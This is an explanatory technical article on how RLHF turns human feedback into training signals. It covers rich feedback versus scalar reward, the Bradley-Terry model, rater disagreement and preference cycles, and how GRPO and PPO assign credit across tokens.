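# Rich human feedback versus scalar reward in training AI systems

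## What feedback on a response contains and how training uses it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. It became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers use it mainly for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tone. In the standard version, people compare responses, a second model learns from the comparisons to score any response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is a *scalar reward*, a single number for the quality of a whole response. People who judge a response usually know more about it than a single number can convey. They can often point to the bad part, explain what is wrong with it and propose something better. Feedback that contains any of this is *rich feedback*, and a growing body of research tries to train on it directly.

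Suppose someone asks a language model, "Does water boil sooner at high altitude?", and the model answers in four sentences:

1. Yes, on the same stove water boils sooner at high altitude.
2. The reason is that air pressure rises with altitude.
3. At 3,000 metres, water boils at about 90 °C instead of 100 °C.
4. Pasta still takes longer to cook there, because the boiling water is cooler.

Only the second sentence is false, and only one word in it is wrong. Air pressure falls with altitude, which lets water boil at a lower temperature.

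### What each form of feedback keeps

A person who spots the error can respond with anything from a click to a rewrite. Their feedback may contain up to four kinds of information: how good the response is, where it fails, what kind of failure it is, and how to fix it.

| Feedback | On the boiling answer | How good | Where | What kind | How to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | One click | Good or bad only | No | No | No |
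| Rating | 2 out of 5 | Yes, in steps | No | No | No |
| Lost comparison | The person prefers another answer | Only relative to that answer | No | No | No |
| Marked span | A "bad" mark on sentence 2 | Roughly | Yes | Only with a label | No |
| Critique | "Sentence 2 is backwards: air pressure falls with altitude." | Roughly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corrected version | "Falls" in place of "rises" | Only that the new version is better | Yes, by comparing the two | No, the reader must infer it | Yes |

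A comparison records which answer lost, but not why it lost or how good either answer was. The boiling answer may have lost because of sentence 2 or because the other answer was shorter, and both answers may have been good. Ranking more responses at once helps only somewhat, because *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that rankings still omit how strong a preference is and the reasons for it. Ratings do record strength, but *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that human scores can be poorly calibrated, so one person's 2 may be another's 3.

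A span is a continuous stretch of a response, such as a phrase or a sentence. Marking a span shows where a strength or fault is, and a label can show what kind it is. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) gives people a list of reasons for liking a span, including "It states a useful fact" and "It's well-organized". For the boiling answer, a similar list of faults would need to include false statements.

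Critiques, meaning rich feedback in ordinary language about a particular response, vary greatly in how much information they contain. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) gives "Misses the ethical concerns" as an example of natural-language feedback. This identifies a kind of failure but not where it occurs or how to fix it. "This is wrong" would contain no more information than a thumbs-down. If a person corrects the boiling answer by rewriting all of it in their own style, the one change that mattered is hard to find among twenty that did not. According to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), corrective feedback generally comes together with other types. Adding a one-line explanation to a correction would fill the gap in the table's last row.

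The information in feedback can be roughly measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a pass/fail reward or a preference label as one bit per response. A five-point rating holds at most 2.3 bits. There are 362,880 ways to order nine responses, so a ranking of them holds about 18 bits, or two per response. Picking out one sentence of four also takes two bits. But the number of bits is a poor guide to how useful feedback is, because the two bits that pick out sentence 2 help someone repair the boiling answer far more than two bits of rank do.

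### From a comparison to an update

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and everything written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the draw produces a marker that ends the response. After "air pressure", the model might have put 70% on "falls" and 20% on "rises", and the draw happened to land on "rises". The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

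$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy* $\pi$, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A response sampled from it is a *rollout*. Training shifts these probabilities. The ideal update for the boiling answer would move probability from "rises" to "falls" at one position and change almost nothing else.

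The standard pipeline is much cruder. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described it for InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats that paper's three steps as the canonical recipe.

- **Demonstrations.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts. The policy learned to predict those answers token by token, on about 13,000 prompts.
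- **A reward model.** For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses each. From every pair in a ranking, a *reward model* learned to score new responses in place of a person. It is a language model whose final layer outputs one number instead of token probabilities, and training fits it so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people prefer (the Bradley-Terry model).
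- **Reinforcement learning.** The policy answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and the updates raised the probability of high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of the first step. This step used no new human labels.

Training with one number per response worked well for InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Anyone arguing for richer feedback has to start from this result.

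The pipeline also discards information that people have supplied. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate a response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answer eleven yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it contained made-up information. They used these answers to evaluate the models but trained the reward model only on the rankings. Lambert reports that some early projects collected preferences on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" and then reduced each answer to a binary choice before training.

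Several algorithms can carry out the last step, and most compute an *advantage*, the number that sets how strongly an update raises or lowers the probability of a token. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which Ouyang and colleagues used, trains an extra network to predict the reward still to come at each token, derives advantages from those predictions, and limits how far one update can move the policy. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) drops the extra network and compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of other rollouts for the same prompt. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as unit tests, that returns pass or fail.

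With any of these signals, the policy faces *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which parts of a response were responsible for the feedback. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that under GRPO the advantage is constant across a rollout. A low score for the boiling answer therefore makes its three true sentences less likely, along with the false one. Over enough rollouts these errors tend to average out, because answers with "falls" will generally score higher than answers with "rises". But the policy needs those repeated rollouts to find a mistake that the person who gave the score could see immediately.

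### Dense reward and rich feedback

Researchers have two remedies for this, which people often confuse. *Dense reward* gives a response numerical rewards at many points instead of one at the end. *Rich feedback* gives more information about the response, in any form.

Suppose an annotator scores the four sentences +1, −1, +1, +1. These scores are dense, and they locate the failure in sentence 2. But the sentence would also get −1 if it were rude or off topic, and the score doesn't single out the word "falls". The critique from the table identifies where the error is, what kind it is and how to fix it. However, it is a single comment on the whole answer and contains no number that PPO or GRPO could use, so a further step has to turn it into an update.

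Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, a post that presents a text-revision method called Feedback Descent, makes the same distinction: dense rewards can help with credit assignment, but a number at every step still leaves out what went wrong and how to fix it. That is right, but the post understates the value of a person's sentence-by-sentence scores, which do show where the problem is. The source of the extra numbers matters. PPO's extra network also yields a different advantage for every token, but it estimates them from final scores with no further human judgment, so they contain nothing that anyone observed about sentence 2.

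Rich feedback can also be turned into a dense signal, with a value for each token. Hübotter and colleagues study programming tasks in which a failed attempt returns an error message, such as a division by zero with its line number and the input that triggered it. A pass/fail reward records only that the attempt failed. Their method adds the message to the model's prompt and recomputes the probability of each token in the failed attempt. If a token's probability drops, that token may be part of the mistake.

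Training methods differ in how much of a verbal judgment they keep. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders them on this scale. At one end, the model trains with the full critique in view. Further along, only a score for each reasoning step remains, and at the far end only a single scalar for a preference between two responses. Song and colleagues place text feedback between scalar rewards and complete demonstrations, because it is richer than a scalar and cheaper than having someone write a demonstration.

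### Why scalars became the standard

Reinforcement learning used scalar rewards long before anyone applied it to language. In the textbook setting, an agent observes a state and acts, the environment returns a number, and the agent learns to maximise the sum of those numbers. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. That reward fully defines the thermostat's goal, but a scalar reward loses information when it represents a person's opinion.

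An early step in that direction was TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions and a model of their scores guided the agent. Today's pipeline descends mainly from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and players of Atari games. The agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score, so the researchers trained a reward model and asked people about less than 1% of the agent's interactions. They asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to choose. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour.

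That reward was scalar but also dense. Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward for every moment and added the rewards up over a clip. In a two-second clip, there is little doubt about what earned the preference. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, first for simple text continuation and then for summaries, and InstructGPT and ChatGPT followed in 2022. Over that time, the amount of behavior judged at once grew. In the usual setup for language models, as Lambert describes it, the whole response counts as one action and receives one reward. Even in a four-sentence response about boiling water, the cause of a low score can be unclear. Stanford AI Lab mentions research agents that work on a task for 5 to 30 minutes and receive a single number for the entire run.

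The post argues that learning from experience does not require scalar supervision, and blames algorithms that were designed for it. History partly supports this. But a scalar reward model can score millions of rollouts that no person will ever read, while a critique such as "Air pressure falls with altitude" applies by itself to one answer, or at best to a family of answers about pressure. Building a reward model from language is harder. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it a challenging inverse learning problem, partly because people speak imprecisely. Lambert lists token-level labels and written feedback among the options researchers have pursued in less detail, because they give a richer signal but are more complicated to collect.

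A robot controller in 2017 had no way to use written criticism, but a language model now can, because it takes text as input. When Hübotter and colleagues show a model the feedback on its own failed attempt, the model can often identify plausible mistakes and propose a correction without a reward model.

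## How the Bradley-Terry model turns judgments into one score

A reward model has to give each response a number, but the people who train it mostly supply choices between responses. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns these choices into numbers by assuming that every response has a hidden strength and that the stronger of two responses is more likely to be chosen. Critics of this step often conflate the formula, the use of a single number, and the decision to ask people only for comparisons, which have different faults and remedies.

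### From choices to scores

Let responses A and B have strengths $p_A$ and $p_B$, both positive. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person prefers A is A's share of the total strength:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so Lambert writes each strength as the exponential of a score, $p = e^{r}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ then gives

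$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The exact shape of the curve comes from an assumption about noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula from a more general model by assuming that the quality difference between two responses follows a logistic distribution centered on the score gap, with scale 1. Normally distributed noise gives a very similar curve, so the choice between the two distributions makes little difference.

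Training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the choices people made. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Training adjusts the model to widen the gap, so the pairs it ranks wrongly change it most.

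If we add the same constant $c$ to the score of every response to a prompt, the gap becomes $(r_A + c) - (r_B + c)$, which is still $r_A - r_B$, so every predicted probability and every loss stays the same. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Comparisons therefore teach the model only differences between responses to the same prompt. An answer about boiling water that scores 4 isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 2. The constant also cancels in GRPO, which compares rollouts for one prompt, but it matters to anyone who reads a raw score as a grade or uses it as a cut-off.

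The size of the gap between two scores has a fixed meaning, because doubling every score would change a predicted preference of 73% to 88%. But the gap measures how reliably people agree, not how much the difference matters to them. Suppose 99% of raters prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one. The fitted gap is $\ln(99/1)$, about 4.6. If raters split 60 to 40 in favour of an answer that includes a safety warning, the gap is $\ln(60/40)$, about 0.4. A policy trained on these scores would gain over ten times as much reward from fixing the typo as from adding the warning.

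### One bit per comparison

A choice between two responses conveys one bit of information if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, and less otherwise. When the model already predicts the choice with 73% confidence, the choice conveys 0.84 bits on average, and some of that reflects the rater's inconsistency.

No later step can recover what the label left out. Information theory has a general result for this, the data processing inequality. If a label $L$ depends on a person's full judgment $J$, and training computes a score $R$ from the label, then

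$$I(J; R) \le I(J; L) \le 1 \text{ bit}$$

where $I$ is the information that one quantity carries about another. A reward model begins as a language model, so it may already contain the fact that air pressure falls with altitude. That can help it score the boiling answer correctly. It still gets at most one bit from the person who judged the pair, even if that person noticed three separate mistakes.

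Finer rating scales raise this limit but don't solve the problem. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, imagine two critiques, one of a correct answer that repeats itself and one of a concise answer full of typos. Both might become a reward of 0.8, which doesn't show that the first answer needs cutting and the second needs proofreading. Any single score has this problem, whatever formula produces it. Luo and colleagues add that some feedback, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", has no obvious numerical equivalent, and they train the policy on the words instead.

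A hundred thousand comparisons can together provide up to a hundred thousand bits of information about what people like. To use that information, the reward model has to learn what the preferred responses have in common.

### Guessing the reason

Zhao describes a medical question with two answers. The rater picks a cautious answer that admits uncertainty over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label does not record how much the caution mattered to the rater, how much the rater minded the extra length, or which of two longer answers the same rater would choose.

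*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the problem with two lists. The first, $\mathbf{z}$, holds a response's qualities, such as accuracy, coherence, politeness and length, and the second, $\mathbf{w}$, holds the weight of each quality in a particular comparison. An ideal score would be the weighted sum $\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{z}$. The label contains neither list, so the reward model has to infer both from correlations across many pairs.

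Suppose a reward model scores only accuracy and length, and in every training pair the preferred answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer. Accuracy and length weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all produce a score gap of 2, and so the same loss. More pairs of this kind would not help distinguish between them. But if the next pair has an answer that is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter than the other, the three sets of weights give it an 88%, 50% and 12% chance of winning, respectively. A rater's remark such as "too long, but at least it's right" would have ruled out the third set.

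Accuracy and length never overlap this perfectly in real data, and the exceptions help correct the weights. Wang and colleagues argue that errors still persist. The model judges each pair by what mattered in similar pairs, where raters may have had other concerns. If preferred responses across the dataset are often detailed or polite, training can also raise the value of detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant. In mathematics, a reward model that outputs a score without any reasoning struggles to check an answer, so it may reward a detailed solution over a correct one. Their argument is theoretical, and it is why they train reward models on people's written critiques.

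Length is the best-known false reason. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among the limitations of Bradley-Terry reward models and suggests a length penalty during training. A reward model can come to favour long answers in two ways. Raters may have chosen for accuracy while the model learned to reward length, in which case the raters' explanations would correct the error. Or length may have swayed the raters themselves, as Lambert suggests in discussing biases in preference data. Raters who don't notice that length sways them won't mention it in a critique, so richer feedback would leave that bias in place.

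### Raters who disagree

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all raters share one set of scores and differ only by noise. Suppose instead that 60% of raters prefer A with probability 0.9, and the other 40% prefer it with probability 0.1. Perhaps the first group wants detail and the second wants brevity. The pooled rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

and the fitted gap is $\ln(0.58/0.42)$, about 0.32. Fitted separately, the groups would have gaps of +2.2 and −2.2. The pooled score describes a mild preference for A that nobody holds.

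The pooled rate can't reveal this problem, because a population in which every rater prefers A with probability 0.58 would produce the same data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences among differing raters, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. For example, suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings would distinguish the two cases, because B always comes second in the first. Ouyang and colleagues collected such rankings for InstructGPT but split them into pairs, which lost this information.

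Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by *Borda count*. Here, this voting rule scores each response by its average chance of beating another response and doesn't account for how much people care.

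Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about it and the other 20% gain 20 units, the average benefit is $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$, but the information loses four out of five comparisons and gets a negative score. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Fitting numerical ratings could recover it if everyone used the same scale. But averaging gives the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences, which they note could also be dangerous.

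Their own remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and the loss for a pair in which people chose A over B is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread pulls the predicted probability towards 50%, so training learns wide ranges for responses whose results are inconsistent. A second version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores.

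They tested both on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They measured the share of variation in scores explained by the response text. A low share is a sign of hidden context. With the mean-and-spread version, the share was 0.89 on the helpfulness pairs, 0.77 on the harmlessness pairs and only 0.53 on the two combined. The method therefore detected hidden context even though the reward model had no labels showing which criterion raters had used for each pair.

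They also gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One answer in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
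| Categorical, using the average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, using a pessimistic score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic score is the 1st percentile of the predicted scores, so a response does well only if almost every plausible judgment of it is good. Using this score roughly halved the standard model's errors but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. The improvement came from using the spread, since the average score alone did worse than the standard model. The test covered only the reward models' choices, not policies trained with those models.

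Distributional learning still cannot identify which raters disagreed or why. It also has to assume a form for the range of scores, because comparisons alone do not determine that form. Recording whether each rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness would have been simpler, and would have made it possible to train a separate score for each criterion.

### Ties and cycles

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* objects that the Bradley-Terry model can give two responses equal scores but assigns no probability to the judgment that they are tied. Raters who have to choose between equally good responses produce random labels, and training on one such label wrongly pushes the scores apart. Some interfaces let raters declare a tie, and the simplest way to use it is to count half a win for each response, which pulls the gap between their scores towards zero. Half-wins record the same result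 whether all raters are indifferent or are evenly split between strong preferences, and whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible.

A deeper problem is that majority preferences can form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, start from Condorcet's paradox, a classic result about voting. If one third of raters rank three answers A > B > C, one third B > C > A, and one third C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can match these majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

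Liu and colleagues prove that, leaving aside ties, a scalar reward can match the majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. Changing the logistic curve would not remove this limit. A cycle can also arise within one person's judgments if different qualities decide different comparisons. Someone who always picks the answer that wins on two out of three criteria can produce the same cycle, with criteria in place of groups.

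How often cycles occur is less clear. When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also prove that the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows, assuming random rankings in which no response is overwhelmingly better than the rest. Raters will agree much more than this when one answer is plainly wrong. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found intransitive choices in 10.8% of cases when the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct acted as judge, which may not match the rate for people. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that cycles in a language model's choices can come from pooling several orderings that are each consistent, much as in Condorcet's example.

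One way to represent cycles is to have the model read both responses together and predict the winner directly. That requires a separate calculation for every pair, and the result can depend on which response comes first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each response a vector. In two dimensions, with vectors $(a_A, b_A)$ and $(a_B, b_B)$, the quantity that replaces the score gap is

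$$s(A \succ B) = a_A b_B - b_A a_B$$

If every $b$ is 1, this reduces to $a_A - a_B$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If three responses have vectors of length 1 pointing 120° apart, each response beats the next with probability $\sigma(0.87)$, or 70%, and the last beats the first with the same probability. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) develops this idea by separating the part of a preference that fits a ranking from the part that does not.

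Zhang and colleagues built four datasets to contain cycles, and their vectors predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley-Terry models. This confirms that the vectors can represent cycles, but not that cycles are common. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the vectors raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% for a 2-billion-parameter model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

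The results for trained policies were mixed. The policy's win rate on a chat benchmark was 41.5% after three rounds of Zhang and colleagues' training method with the larger reward model, against 38.6% with a Bradley-Terry reward. But its answers averaged 3,249 tokens instead of 1,969, and after a correction for length its win rate was lower, 39.0% against 40.4%. A reward model with a more flexible formula still learns from the same one-bit labels, so it can learn the same false reasons for preferring an answer.

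Nash learning from human feedback, a more radical option, trains a policy without a reward, aiming for one that no rival policy can beat more than half the time. In Condorcet's example, it would give each of the three answers a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that the ideal solution mixes several answers unless one answer beats every other by majority. Mixing answers preserves some minority preferences, but each user still gets an answer at random instead of the one that suits them.

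### What a better formula cannot fix

| Problem | Where it comes from | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| A tie is not a possible outcome | The Bradley-Terry formula | A formula with three outcomes |
| Cycles have no representation | Any single score per response | Vectors, or a model that reads both responses |
| Different faults get the same score | Any single score per response | Separate scores, or feedback in words |
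| Nobody knows how much a difference matters | Asking only which response is better | Ratings or graded comparisons |
| Nobody knows the reason for a choice | Asking only for an overall judgment | Labels for qualities, marked spans or critiques |
| Groups of raters blend into one | Pooling judgments and using one score | Recording who judged, and by what criterion |

Much of the mathematical work on alternatives addresses the first two rows. For training language models, the lack of reasons is probably a bigger problem than cycles, because it affects every comparison and cycles affect only some. Collecting those reasons requires asking people for more than a preference.

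Developers still have good reasons to ask only for comparisons. Comparisons are quick, as Christiano and colleagues found with their robot videos. Zhao observes that a person may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can still confidently say which of two responses is better. Raters also don't need to share a scale. A harsh rater who would give two answers 2 and 3 makes the same choice as a generous one who would give them 4 and 5. Luo and colleagues worry that high rewards are easier to earn on simple mathematics than on hard programming, but comparing two answers to the same prompt avoids this problem.

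Averaging many comparisons also reduces noise. If raters prefer A 73% of the time, 100 independent comparisons estimate that rate with a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, and 10,000 reduce it to 0.44. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response, Bradley-Terry training still generally recovers the order of average benefits. The condition fails when the noise differs between responses, as with the Pell Grant, which matters enormously to some students and hardly at all to others. Averaging also doesn't correct mistakes that raters share. If most of them slightly overrate long answers, another 10,000 comparisons will make the reward model reproduce that bias more precisely.

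## How one score is spread over a whole response

Training needs a rule that turns the score of a whole response into a signal that makes each token more or less likely. GRPO gives every token in the response the same signal. PPO uses a second network to estimate how much credit each token deserves, but these estimates are often poor.

### One reward at the last token

In a response of $T$ tokens, each token could earn its own reward $r_t$, but the usual setup puts the whole reward on the last one:

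$$r_t = 0 \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad r_T = R(x, y)$$

Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise the average reward $J(\theta)$. The parameters affect the reward only through the responses that the policy happens to draw, so there is no direct way to differentiate it. The *policy gradient* gets around this with the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and

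$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x, y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

Each term in the sum is the direction that would make one token more likely. The same reward multiplies all of them.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, give the example of a question about whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. The answer begins with "Yes" and scores 0.8, all of which goes to the marker that ends the response. They object that "Yes", the word that decides the answer, gets a reward of zero. But the policy gradient credits a token with all the reward that comes after it, which is 0.8 for every token here, so "Yes" gets the same credit as "indeed" later in the same sentence.

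If all rewards are positive, this formula pushes every sampled response up, good or bad. Subtracting a *baseline* $b$ from the reward fixes that. As long as $b$ does not depend on the token drawn, the average gradient stays the same, because at each position

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A good baseline reduces noise without changing what the policy learns on average. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, and GRPO and PPO differ mainly in their choice of baseline.

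### The same push on eighty tokens

GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for one prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose each sentence of the boiling answer has 20 tokens, the answer scores 0.4 and the group averages 0.6. The advantage is −0.2 for all 80 tokens, though 60 of them belong to true sentences. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that every token in a response gets the same advantage whenever the only reward comes at the end.

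The same advantage moves different tokens by different amounts. A model computes its token probabilities from raw scores called logits, and the push on the logit of token $v$ is the advantage times $(1 - \pi(v))$ if $v$ is the token drawn, or times $-\pi(v)$ if it isn't. The model wrote "rises", which it had given a probability of 20%, and it had given "falls" 70%. With an advantage of −0.2, the push on "rises" is $-0.2 \times 0.8 = -0.16$ and the push on "falls" is $+0.14$, which is the right correction. But if the model wrote "cooler" in sentence 4 with a probability of 50%, the push on that word is −0.10 even though it is correct. For a token with a probability of 99%, the push is only −0.002. The correct words that are penalized most are therefore the ones the model was unsure about.

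The score per token also depends on the response's length. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, so the boiling answer's −0.2 becomes −0.0025 for each of its 80 tokens. An equally bad answer of 160 tokens would get half as much per token. Lambert warns that such length effects can lead a model to overthink, and describes a variant that divides by the same fixed length for every response.

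### PPO's learned value function

PPO's extra network, the *critic*, predicts the final reward from $s_t$, the prompt and the text written before step $t$. This prediction is called the *value*, $V(s_t)$. If the value drops while the model writes a sentence, that sentence probably lowered the reward.

For the boiling answer, treat each sentence as one step. Suppose the critic predicts 0.60 before the answer starts, 0.65 after sentence 1, 0.35 after sentence 2 and 0.40 after sentence 3, and the final reward is 0.40. The change at each step is

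$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where the value after the end is zero. The four changes are +0.05, −0.30, +0.05 and 0. They add up to −0.20, the advantage that GRPO gave to every token.

PPO usually computes advantages from these changes by *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE). For sentence 1 it works as follows.

1. **Look ahead by different distances.** One step ahead, the estimate is $0.65 - 0.60 = +0.05$. Two steps ahead it is $0.35 - 0.60 = -0.25$, and three steps ahead it is $-0.20$. At the end the actual reward replaces the prediction, which gives $0.40 - 0.60 = -0.20$.
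2. **Weight the estimates.** Short looks depend heavily on the critic being right. Long looks depend on the real reward but include the luck of every later sentence. GAE gives the first estimate a weight of $1 - \lambda$, multiplies the weight by $\lambda$ for each further step, and gives the last estimate whatever remains. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125.
3. **Add them up.** The result is −0.09. The algebra simplifies to a sum of the changes, in which later changes count for less:

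$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}$$

| Method | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 (false) | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| GAE, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.20 | −0.25 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| GAE, $\lambda = 0.5$ | −0.09 | −0.28 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| GAE, $\lambda = 0$ | +0.05 | −0.30 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the sentences after the mistake receive no penalty, because the critic already predicts a low score by then. Sentence 1 is still penalized for the mistake that followed it. Only $\lambda = 0$ penalizes the false sentence alone, and it relies entirely on the critic's estimates to do so.

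In practice each step is a token, and a common setting is $\lambda = 0.95$. The weight of the last change at the first of 80 tokens is then $0.95^{79}$, or 1.7%. At a distance of 1,000 tokens it is effectively zero, so the credit given to early tokens depends entirely on the critic. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) identifies this decay as one reason PPO failed when used to train a model on long mathematical reasoning. The other reason was that the critic started as a copy of the reward model, as is common, and the reward model tends to score unfinished answers low. Values then rose simply because the text was getting longer, which made early tokens look better than they were, and the policy learned to write short answers. Training the critic beforehand, and training it with $\lambda = 1$, raised the score on a mathematics competition (AIME) from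 5.6 to 49.0.

Even a carefully tuned critic can be wrong about individual steps. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) measured the true value at points in a model's mathematical solutions by having the model complete the solution from each point 256 times. The critic's predictions eventually came within 0.05 of the true value in 65% of cases. But for most of training, it was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Explained variance, a standard measure of critic quality, was high throughout this comparison, at 0.7 to 0.9. A critic can apparently distinguish easy problems from hard ones and still fail to identify which steps are good.

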